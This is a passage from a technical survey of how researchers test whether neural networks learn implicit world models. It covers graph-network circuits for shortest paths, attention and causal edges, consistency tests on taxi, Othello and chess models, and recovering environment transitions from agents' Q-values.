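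The full network worked on the larger test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final circuit of 10 connections did not work alone until about 3,000. The smallest sufficient circuit that He and colleagues report had 73 connections after 1,000 passes and 31 after 2,000. The extra connections were a necessary part of the correct computation until the penalty concentrated it in fewer neurons, whereas in some other networks training first produces a mechanism that memorises examples and later removes it. A network can therefore follow a correct rule well before the rule is easy to read from its parameters.

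A variant of the experiment left a larger part of the rule to training. The graphs had no edges from nodes to themselves, so the built-in minimum ignored a node's current distance. The network learned to make this comparison from the identity

$$\min(x,y)=x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y),$$

with the best offer from a neighbour as $x$ and the node's own distance as $y$. If these are 6 and 5, for example, the result is $6-1=5$. This circuit had 17 connections and did not generalise alone until about 18,000 passes.

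The same method exposed a shortcut in a network with two tasks. Besides distances, this network had to predict which nodes the source can reach in two steps. Breadth-first search does this by spreading a mark from the source to its neighbours, then to theirs. The network answered correctly for every test node, but its circuit was almost identical to the one for distances. It computed reachability as

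$$\text{score}=-0.2927\,z+2.6463,$$

where $z$ is the neuron that holds the distance. The score is positive when $z$ is below about 9, so the network calls a node reachable if it is close enough. By this formula, a sufficiently long edge should make it call a reachable node unreachable. Accuracy on 300 test graphs gave no sign of this, although many of them were much larger than the training graphs.

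Results were more mixed for a network that He and colleagues trained on seven graph algorithms at once, using graphs of up to 16 nodes. On graphs of 80 nodes, it was 98% accurate for breadth-first search and 83% for Bellman-Ford, but only 48% for Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes, and 36% for depth-first search. The circuits for the three algorithms that use edge lengths overlapped considerably, so the network reused components for related tasks. When accuracy is this low, the circuits show what the network computes, but they do not implement the textbook algorithm.

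### Which rules message passing can learn

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extend the guarantee beyond Bellman-Ford. Let $f$ be the trained network and $f^*$ the algorithm. For any input $x$ and any training input $x_i$,

$$|f(x)-f^*(x)|\le|f(x)-f(x_i)|+|f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+|f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|.$$

The middle term is the training error. The outer terms are small if $x$ is close to $x_i$ and neither function changes quickly. A penalty in the loss limits how quickly the network's output can change, so a low loss guarantees accuracy everywhere if every possible input is close to one of finitely many training inputs.

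Wittig and colleagues prove that a finite training set can come close to every graph, however large, for networks that aggregate messages with a mean, a minimum, a maximum or a suitably normalised sum. This covers a fixed number of Bellman-Ford steps, dynamic programming with a limited number of stages, and a version of PageRank, which scores web pages by the pages linked to them. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary sums, because these can reflect how many neighbours a node has. Nodes with one, two, three or more neighbours can then be equally far apart by the distance the proof uses, in which case no finite set comes close to them all. Networks that use ordinary sums may still learn these algorithms, but without this guarantee.

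Standard message-passing networks cannot compute some other rules. If all edges of the square A–B–D–C have the same length and nothing marks the source, every node starts with the same value and receives the same messages, so all four nodes have identical vectors after any number of layers. The network therefore cannot give D a greater distance from A than B. In an experiment on random 64-node graphs, the test error was about 0.97 without a mark on the source and 0.0035 with one. Even with a mark, standard networks cannot compute the total edge length of a minimum spanning tree, the quantity that Prim's algorithm minimises.

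For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues also reduce the training set to $K+1$ paths and replace the count of nonzero parameters with a penalty that gradient descent can minimise. But they assume exactly $K$ layers and a single number per message, and both the penalty and the edge lengths in the training graphs grow exponentially with $K$. Their theorems still don't guarantee that gradient descent reaches the required loss, though it did in their experiments with two and three steps.

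### Attention as evidence of edges

In these networks every neighbour's message enters the minimum on equal terms. Graph networks with attention give each neighbour a weight, and it is tempting to read a large weight as a sign that two nodes interact. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found that the original graph attention network (GAT), published in 2018, can't support this reading. Instead of a transformer's dot product, GAT scores neighbour $j$ of node $i$ by

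$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\bigl(a_1\cdot Wh_i+a_2\cdot Wh_j\bigr),$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $W$ are parameters and LeakyReLU is an increasing function. For a given $i$, the first term is the same for all neighbours, so their order depends only on the second term, which doesn't involve $i$. Brody and colleagues call this static attention. In the undirected square, A and D both have B and C as neighbours. If A attends more to B than to C, then so does D, whatever the parameters are. A large weight on B may thus mean only that B ranks highly for every node. Additional heads do not remove the problem, because each has a fixed ranking of its own.

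To test the consequences, they connected a set of nodes that each had a letter to a second set that each had a letter and a number. Each node in the first set had to output the number that went with its letter, so different nodes needed to attend to different neighbours. GAT with one head could not even fit the training data. With eight heads it fitted the training data but generalised poorly. The corrected version, GATv2, applies the non-linear function before the final dot product:

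$$e_{ij}=a\cdot\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\bigl(W[h_i,h_j]\bigr).$$

The ranking can now depend on both nodes, and GATv2 reached 100% accuracy in training and testing with as many as 100 letters.

An attention mechanism that can pick out the true edges doesn't necessarily do so. El and colleagues trained small transformers to classify scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and university web pages, and compared their attention with the links between these documents. They averaged the attention matrices of each layer's heads and multiplied the results across layers. If $i$ attends to $j$ in the second layer and $j$ attends to $k$ in the first, the product records that information can pass from $k$ to $i$. They kept the largest entries, about as many as there were links, and used the F1 score to measure how well these entries matched the links.

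The table compares free attention with attention biased towards nodes a few links away, for networks with one layer and two heads. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy, biased | Accuracy, free | Link F1, biased | Link F1, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 84 | 69 | 61.58 | 0.38 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 67 | 71 | 61.38 | 0.85 |
| Texas (web pages) | 78 | 78 | 58.31 | 1.22 |
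| Wisconsin (web pages) | 78 | 80 | 58.78 | 0.95 |

Free attention stayed below 4% on all seven datasets and in all configurations. Picking the same number of node pairs at random would score about 0.14% on Cora and 1% on Texas, so most of these matches are close to chance. The formula for free attention doesn't include the links, so the network could only have recovered them by inferring them from the text. The low scores are therefore evidence that the classification task doesn't require a network to discover the graph, not that a network ignored a graph it had received. The high scores for biased attention don't show that the network discovered the graph, because the bias already contains the distances between nodes.

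On the web pages, the two kinds of network reached similar accuracy with different flows of information. The biased networks attended mostly to the node they were classifying, especially with two layers. In the free networks, a few reference nodes received strong attention from all the others, and El and colleagues suggest that the networks classify each page by comparing it with these. On Cora, the free networks were 15 percentage points less accurate, so the links there contained useful information that free attention did not replace.

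### Soft attention in networks that predict dynamics

Training a network to predict the next state doesn't ensure that its attention matches the true interactions, even though an object's next state, unlike a web page's category, depends on what acts on it. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) explains why. Suppose only object 1 affects object 2, and the scene contains many other objects. To predict object 2, a transformer needs some attention on object 1, but any amount above zero can be enough. The prediction loss doesn't prevent the transformer from attending more to irrelevant objects and ignoring what it receives from them. A threshold on the attention weights may then keep false edges or discard the true one.

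SPARTAN is an explicit world model that predicts the next state of every object in a scene and replaces this soft attention with hard attention. For each pair of objects and each layer, it draws a 0 or a 1 with

$$P(A_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j),$$

where $q_i=W_Qh_i$, $k_j=W_Kh_j$ and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. If $A_{ij}$ is 0, object $i$ receives no message from object $j$ in that layer. The edges depend on the current state, as they should in a physical scene. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddles follow the ball all the time but affect it only when they hit it.

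Because information can also pass through intermediate objects from one layer to the next, SPARTAN counts paths through all $L$ layers,

$$\bar A=(A^{L}+I)\cdots(A^{2}+I)(A^{1}+I),$$

where the identity matrix $I$ accounts for each object keeping its own information from layer to layer. An entry of at least 1 in $\bar A$ counts as a causal edge. Training minimises the expected total number of paths on the condition that the prediction error stays at or below that of a fully connected network. A false edge then adds to the penalty, and removing a true one raises the prediction error.

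Lei and colleagues compared the learned edges with the true ones in Pong and in CREATE, a simulation of balls, walls, ladders and cannons. For recorded road traffic, they compared them with human judgements of which vehicles influence a given car. The structural Hamming distance in the table is the average number of edges by which the learned graph differs from the reference. Lower is better for both measures. The fixed-graph network learns one set of edges and uses it at every moment.

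| Network | Pong: prediction error | Pong: edge distance | CREATE: prediction error | CREATE: edge distance | Traffic: prediction error | Traffic: edge distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 246.6 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Soft-attention transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 265.5 | 6.29 | 0.51 | 10.6 |
| Fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 277.4 | 8.77 | – | – |

SPARTAN made about a quarter as many edge errors as the soft-attention transformer in Pong, and fewer than a fifth as many in CREATE. The comparison favoured the transformer, because the researchers chose its threshold to best match the true graph, which would be unknown in practice. In Pong and traffic the two networks predicted almost equally well, so good predictions are poor evidence that a network's attention follows the true interactions. SPARTAN's predictions were also more stable than the transformer's when the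 researchers removed objects that had no causal effect on the object being predicted.

The traffic result is weaker evidence than the other two because Lei and colleagues describe the human labels as subjective. In the simulations, the network received the objects already separated by their true outlines, so it only had to find the connections between them. There is also no proof that the sparsest accurate graph is the causal one. For example, if two objects always move together, either may predict a third equally well, and the penalty favours keeping only one edge but doesn't determine which.

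## Behavioural tests of whether a model's transitions are consistent

A behavioural test examines only a network's outputs, not its activations or parameters. If the network has a single set of states and transitions, its predictions after different histories must be consistent with one another. Tests can check this using the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages from the 1950s: two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

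Suppose every sequence in the four-state environment finishes with an end symbol, which is legal only in D. The histories "left right" and "right left" then have the same single continuation, the end symbol. After "left" the only legal move is right, and after "right" it is left, so the histories "left" and "right" lead to different states. Two states can differ in more than one continuation. For example, A allows "left" and B doesn't, and although both allow "right", the sequence "right left" is legal only from A. In larger environments, two states may allow the same next moves and differ only several moves later.

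### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), built two tests on this theorem. In their terms, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold $\varepsilon$, usually 0.01. Take two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$. The true boundary contains every continuation that is legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, cut off at the first token that makes the difference. For A and B, it consists of "left" and "right left". The model's boundary is the same kind of set for continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Two scores compare these sets:

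$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{true boundary continuations accepted after } s_1 \text{ but not } s_2}{\text{all true boundary continuations}},$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{model boundary continuations legal from } q_1 \text{ but not } q_2}{\text{all model boundary continuations}}.$$

The compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary for such a pair is empty, so the pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. The distinction test uses pairs that lead to different states and measures precision and recall.

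Two flawed models of the four-state environment show why both tests are necessary. One only counts moves, giving left and right equal probability for two steps and then predicting the end symbol. The other uses only the latest move and gives equal probability to the opposite move and the end symbol.

| Model | Compression: "left right" and "right left" | Distinction: "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|
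| Counts moves | passes | fails, with a recall of 0 |
| Uses only the latest move | fails | passes |
| True transitions | passes | passes |

Checking only whether the next predicted move is legal can miss such faults. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh encodes nothing about the board. With 1,000 rows, its next move is still legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full, but its boundary recall is 0.

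### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a street graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin and a destination, then a list of compass directions, then an end symbol. It omits the intersections in between, so the network has to infer the current location. One set of routes consisted of shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another used shortest paths computed after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks.

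| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks score very well on the usual measures. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin and destination pairs. But it failed the compression test 90% of the time, and even the network trained on random walks failed half the time. When the compression test compared only the next token after each pair of histories, the random-walk network scored 100%, so its inconsistencies appeared only over longer continuations.

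The scores depend on the threshold $\varepsilon$. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.000001 raised the random-walk network's compression score to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the network then accepted almost everything. At a threshold of 0.0001, the same network did fairly well on both tests, with 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall. The two networks trained on shortest paths had a distinction recall of at most 0.34 at every threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried.

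The advantage of random walks has several possible causes. The network trained on them had about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path network and about 39 times as many training tokens. Size alone can't explain the advantage, because the network trained on noisy shortest paths was equally large and did no better than the small one. Random walks also reach the same intersection by many more routes. The tests favour random walks too. A network with a perfect map that had learned to predict only efficient routes would give legal but roundabout turns a low probability, which would lower its distinction recall.

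The detour test avoids this last problem by checking only whether the finished route is valid. Vafa and colleagues let each network generate a route but sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk network produced valid routes every time with 10% replaced. With 75% replaced, 74% of its routes were valid, or 51% if the replacement was always the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

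They also reconstructed a street map from routes that each network generated for 6,400 random pairs of intersections. The algorithm used real streets wherever it could. When a route contained an illegal turn, the algorithm added a false street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one that made the most later turns legal. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors at the same rate to valid routes. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

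### What a failed consistency test shows

The reconstructed map describes the network's outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and found a much better map there. They found a direction in the activations for each intersection by comparing average activations there with those elsewhere. At the best layer, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time on new data.

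Beckmann and colleagues then inserted the code for one intersection, gave the network a legal move, and measured which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This test goes further than the Othello edits, which changed a board without checking how the next move updated it. They also found that erasing the network's codes for earlier positions made the current position harder to decode, but erasing its record of earlier moves did not. The code for the current position therefore depends on the codes for previous positions, which probes alone could not establish.

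They trace the illegal turns to interference between codes. The 4,516 codes share a small part of the activation space, with 90% of their variance in 244 of 1,600 dimensions. The signal for the current position becomes weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. These conditions hold at 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the routes used to reconstruct the map. When the signal is weak, another intersection's code can dominate and promote a turn that is illegal at the taxi's real position. Removing the interference reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

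Compression failures had a similar cause. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories. In every pair, both histories produced the code for the correct shared intersection, but 94 pairs still failed the test. Moving the destination further away, with the histories unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. A failed compression test shows that the network's predictions are inconsistent, but not that it encodes the two histories as different states, because the longer continuation may have caused the error. Teoh and colleagues used the same benchmark and chose their test routes so that errors would be more likely to reflect an incoherent map than difficulty with long routes.

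This defence applies best to the random-walk network, which had already passed the distinction test. It doesn't necessarily apply to networks trained on shortest paths, whose routes failed after a few detours. Even in the random-walk network, the map doesn't guarantee reliable behaviour, because the interference is part of how the network stores the map.

Changing the training objective may make a model's transitions more consistent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens ahead improves compression on the taxi benchmark, and that adding a method that aligns internal representations improves it further and makes routes more robust to detours. But the detour test replaced only 1% of turns, and at that rate the original random-walk network already produced valid routes 99% of the time.

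### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT, whose activations encode the board according to probes. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's choices, 97% of games were still valid for the version trained on random games, compared with 5% for the version trained on championship games.

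The compression score of zero may overstate the network's inconsistency. A network that imitates strong players gives weak but legal moves a low probability, so such a move can be above the threshold after one history and below it after another, even if the network represents the same board after both. Detours are better evidence against this network because they expose illegal moves directly.

The test for language models used puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow, and a new statement is legal if at least one of those arrangements satisfies it. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The highest score among the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, was 0.53. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and a single disagreement among five sampled statements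 was enough to fail a pair. A failure could therefore come from a mistake in reasoning rather than from an inconsistent representation of the seats.

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five frontier models explore small grid worlds without rewards, then asked them to predict hidden parts of the grid, detect changes in its rules, or plan. People did substantially better, which the researchers attribute to differences in how people and models explored and updated their beliefs.

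### Forcing errors in chess

A test on random histories may miss rare situations in which a network fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) searches for such situations with an adversary that plays chess against the network. The paper calls a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal history. One illegal move therefore disproves soundness, and the test needs no probability threshold.

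The adversary plays white and makes only legal moves. The strongest version examines each legal move and chooses the one after which the network gives its most probable illegal reply the highest probability:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\ \max_{b\ \text{illegal after}\ a}\ M(b\mid s,a).$$

Here $s$ is the game so far and $M$ is the network's predicted probability. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with the same architecture on six datasets, using four training recipes. The first recipe was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the network to give equal probability to all legal tokens, which teaches the rules more directly. The other two combined each of these objectives with a linear probe trained alongside the network to predict the board.

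The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games in which the strongest adversary forced an error. Each game started from ten moves of a training game, and the networks sampled from their four most probable tokens. The second column shows how often the networks trained on next tokens made legal moves in ordinary test games.

| Training games | Legal moves, ordinary games | Next token | All legal tokens | Next token and probe | All legal tokens and probe |
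|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 million random | 99.14 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.86 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.77 | 78.7 | 98.1 | 81.5 | 98.5 |
| 16 million by online players | 99.85 | 65.4 | 97.9 | 61.6 | 97.7 |

None of the networks was sound. The errors counted include wrong predictions that the game is over, as well as illegal chess moves. When the network trained on 10 million random games always chose its most probable token, the adversary forced an error in 97.2% of games, but an illegal move in only 44.5%. Training on all legal tokens delayed errors more than it prevented them. For the same dataset, it lengthened the average game under attack from 52 moves to 81. Many networks, especially those trained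 in this way on large datasets, became unreliable as soon as games exceeded 150 moves, the maximum in the training data, although a rule for updating the board should not depend on the move number.

Unlike in Othello, the networks that best resisted attack had trained on real games, partly because those games kept them in familiar positions. When the network trained on online games always chose its most probable token, the adversary succeeded about 39% of the time after openings from the training data, 67% after 20 random legal moves, and 86% after 60.

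Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the boards that their probes read from the final layer affect the next move. An adversary that chose moves to maximise the probe's error was often less effective at provoking illegal moves than one that moved at random. For networks trained on the larger datasets, at least 81% of the illegal moves that the error-maximising adversary provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe reported. Training the probe jointly with the network raised the probe's accuracy to nearly 100% on the large datasets but hardly improved soundness. The directions in the activations that would most improve the probe were almost at right angles to those that would most improve the next-token prediction.

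Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed boards have a limited causal role, but they probed only the last layer, where all that remains is to convert activations into token scores. The network may have used the board in earlier layers and kept a copy that no longer affected its prediction. In a different chess network, Davis and colleagues changed the predicted moves by editing the represented board. Together, the two results are evidence against assuming that a final-layer probe shows what determines the move, but they are not evidence that the network makes no use of the board.

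### Extrapolating from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a network on a small new dataset and examine how it generalises, rather than testing it on its original task. Many functions fit a small dataset, so the one the network learns shows its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions over others. If the network organises its inputs by the environment's states, it should tend to learn functions of those states.

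In the four-state environment, one could assign a random 0 or 1 to each state and fine-tune the network on a few histories labelled in this way. Suppose D gets a 1, and the training examples include "left right" but not "right left". A network that extrapolates by state will also give "right left" a 1. Repeating this with new random labels produces two scores. Write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the prediction on input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the true state. The scores are

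$$\text{R-IB}=P\bigl(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr),$$

$$\text{D-IB}=P\bigl(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\bigr).$$

R-IB measures whether a network makes similar predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether its predictions differ when the states differ. A score of 1 is perfect on both. After fine-tuning on small Othello datasets, a transformer already trained on games scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while one with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the transformer rely more on the board when extrapolating.

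Other results suggest that the networks instead group states by their legal next moves. Different boards with the same legal moves received more similar predictions than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues similarly found that, in the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns had similar codes. Next-token training rewards this grouping directly, whereas differences that matter only several moves later affect the loss less immediately.

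The best-known result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, recording the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. On new systems, its predicted positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the force between a planet and the sun is

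$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on simple functions of this state, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict forces, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits given data, to describe its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true state.

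This is good evidence that the transformer did not extrapolate according to Newton's law, but it is not evidence that the transformer lacked any consistent model of orbits. Kepler predicted planetary positions from ellipses without a concept of gravitational force, and a network can do the same. A light planet's mass also barely affects its orbit, so the training sequences contain little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula. Finally, fine-tuning may fail to use information that the network represents.

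*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to specific design choices. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. A linear map from its learned embeddings to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, too imprecise for accurate distances. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from accumulating. With a long context, the new transformers fitted ellipses to the past trajectory. When attention could reach only the most recent positions, they formed representations of the gravitational force. Under Newton's laws, two successive positions approximately determine the next one, so the short window favoured a local transition rule.

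### Extracting a graph with discrete codes

Forcing a network to use a limited set of states makes those states easier to test. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, trained transformers on random walks through rooms of 15 by 20 positions. The network received the actions and the colour of each position, and had to predict the next colour. The rooms had only four colours, and one 4 by 4 patch appeared twice, so a single observation could not reveal the position.

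Their modified transformer has a discrete bottleneck, which replaces each output vector with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes. The network must then predict the next colour from this code and the next action alone. After training, the researchers ran it on walks and counted how often action $j$ took code $i$ to code $k$:

$$C_{ijk}=\#\{n:\ s_n=i,\ a_n=j,\ s_{n+1}=k\}.$$

Discarding rare transitions left a graph with labelled actions that an ordinary shortest-path program could use for planning. Each planning problem was to find a shorter route between two positions on a walk than the walk itself. The last column compares the extracted graph with the true one, where 0 is a perfect match.

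| Network | Next colour correct | Shorter route found | Length relative to the optimum | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 | – |
| Bottleneck, one step ahead | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 | 0.532 |
| Bottleneck, three steps ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 | 0.124 |
| Bottleneck, next colour and next code | 98.7% | 99.2% | 1.0 | 0.118 |

All four networks predicted the next colour almost perfectly, but only the last two produced accurate maps. A bottleneck trained to predict one step ahead merged different positions whose neighbours had the same colours, which created false shortcuts. Predicting three steps ahead separated most of these positions. The Myhill-Nerode theorem would suggest this result, because states that agree on the next observation may differ on later ones.

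The ordinary transformer's poor routes could be due to the planning method rather than the lack of a map. Dedieu and colleagues sampled 100 random continuations from it and looked for one that reached the target, whereas they used an exact search program to plan with the other networks. The extracted graph depends on counts that the researchers made outside the network, so it shows that the codes correspond to positions but not that the network can compute the next code itself. The version that also predicts its next code does learn to compute it from the current code and action, but it is explicitly trained to do so, so its transition model is no longer implicit.

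## What policies and values reveal about transitions

Consistency tests compare a network's predictions after different histories, but an agent trained on rewards may output only actions, or a value for each action, and no predictions of future states. If the agent has learned to pursue enough different goals, a researcher can still calculate the environment's transitions from these outputs. This alone doesn't show that the agent's parameters encode the transitions, because part of the result may come from the calculation itself.

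### Why one goal is not enough

In the four-state environment, with a reward of 1 for entering D and a discount factor of 0.9, swapping the destinations of left and right at A leaves both Q-values at 0.9. The same value equivalence arises in any maze where several cells are the same distance from the goal. This doesn't harm an agent that has only that goal, and Letcher and colleagues note that some planners, including MuZero, learn models that are only value equivalent to the real environment.

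If we now add a second goal, with a reward of 1 for entering B, left still has a Q-value of 0.9 for the first goal and has 1 for the second, while right has 0.9 and 0. In a deterministic environment, only an action that leads to B can have the pair (0.9, 1), and only one that leads to C can have (0.9, 0), so the Q-values now determine where each action leads.

### Solving the Bellman equation for the transitions

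Letcher and colleagues developed this idea into a method called P-learning. It keeps an agent's Q-values, policy and rewards fixed, and adjusts a candidate transition function until it satisfies the Bellman equation. Q-learning uses the same equation to adjust Q-values to the environment's transitions.

Let $P(s,a)$ be the column of probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$, with one entry per possible next state, and $Q(s,a)$ the column of Q-values, with one entry per goal. For a finite environment, the Bellman equation becomes a linear system:

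$$M\,P(s,a)=Q(s,a),\qquad M_{gk}=r_g(s_k)+\gamma V_g(s_k).$$

Each entry of $M$ is the reward for arriving in state $s_k$ under goal $g$, plus the discounted value of continuing from there. For an agent that acts optimally in the four-state environment, $M$ is:

| Goal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter D | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Enter B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

P-learning starts from a guess $P_0$ and repeats the update

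$$P_{n+1}=P_n-\alpha M^{\top}(MP_n-Q).$$

The product $MP_n$ contains the Q-values that the current guess implies, so each update reduces their difference from the agent's. Letcher and colleagues prove that for $0<\alpha<2/\sigma_{\max}^2$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $M$, the guesses converge to

$$P_\infty=M^{+}Q+(I-M^{+}M)P_0 .$$

Here $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. If the rank of $M$ equals the number of states, the second term is zero and the result doesn't depend on the guess. Otherwise the second term preserves the part of the guess that the Q-values don't constrain.

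This part can be nearly everything. Suppose P-learning uses only the goal of entering D and the action left at A, and starts by giving each of the four states a probability of 0.25. That guess implies a Q-value of 0.9025, very close to the agent's 0.9, so P-learning stops at about 0.249 for each state. These estimates reproduce the Q-value exactly but give almost no information about where left leads. They also add up to slightly less than 1 because the basic update doesn't keep them valid as probabilities, though Letcher and colleagues also give a version that does.

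### How many goals are enough

If the environment is deterministic, the columns of $M$ only have to differ from one another. The next state is then the one whose column is closest to $Q(s,a)$. A single goal is enough for almost every possible reward function. A reward only for entering D is an exception, because it gives B and C the same entry. Adding a small random amount to the reward for each state removes such ties. The method still returns exactly the right transitions when the Q-values are inaccurate, as long as the errors are small compared with the gap between the two most similar columns.

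In a stochastic environment, having as many goals as states is enough for almost every reward function. Two goals are too few in the example. Suppose A had a third action that led to B or C with equal probability. Its Q-values would be 0.9 and 0.5, the same as those of an action that led to A with probability 0.5, to B with 0.05 and to D with 0.45. If an action can lead to at most $N$ states, fewer goals are enough, namely $N-1$ when the researcher knows which states these are and $2N-1$ otherwise.

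Knowing more about how an agent pursues one goal cannot, in general, replace information about other goals. Letcher and colleagues construct stochastic environments with four or more states in which the Q-values for one goal do not determine the transitions, even if they are known for every policy and every discount factor.

When states are continuous, a finite number of goals can still be enough to determine deterministic dynamics with certain smooth reward functions. For stochastic dynamics, the proofs cover only agents that use the same policy for every goal, and they require goals that fill a whole region.

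### What P-learning recovered from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested the finite case in FourRooms, a small grid world with 68 open cells. They extracted transition models from agents trained on different numbers of goals, computed policies using only those models, and evaluated the policies in the real environment on two unseen goals.

| Variant | Training goals | Return on unseen goals | Extra help for the extraction |
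|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic moves | 1 | optimal | random amounts added to the training rewards; one next cell per action |
| Windy: half of all moves turn 90 degrees | 4 | within about 1% of the optimum | only the current cell and its four neighbours allowed as next cells |
| Teleporting: four cells send the agent to a random cell of the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of the optimum | none of these |

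The results for one and four goals depend partly on the extra help. In the deterministic variant, each cell has its own random reward, which effectively labels it. In the windy variant, the extraction has to find five probabilities per action instead of 68. The teleporting result is the most impressive, because 20 goals are far fewer than the 68 that the general theorem requires. But most moves in that variant are deterministic, which may make it easier than an environment where every move is random.

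In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the state consists of the joints' angles and angular velocities. The agents had only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. Their Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. One likely reason is that P-learning looks for transitions along which the Q-values are consistent with one another, and Q-learning can make them consistent along real transitions even when the values are wrong overall.

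The extraction procedure may also account for part of this result. It represents the next state as the current state plus a correction that starts near zero, and an arm moves little in one short time step. A model that predicted no movement would therefore be a useful baseline. The policies are better evidence, since such a model would be useless for planning. Policies computed in the extracted model were close to optimal when the goal was a fingertip position twice as far away as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, or a particular pair of angular velocities, although no training reward had referred directly to velocity.

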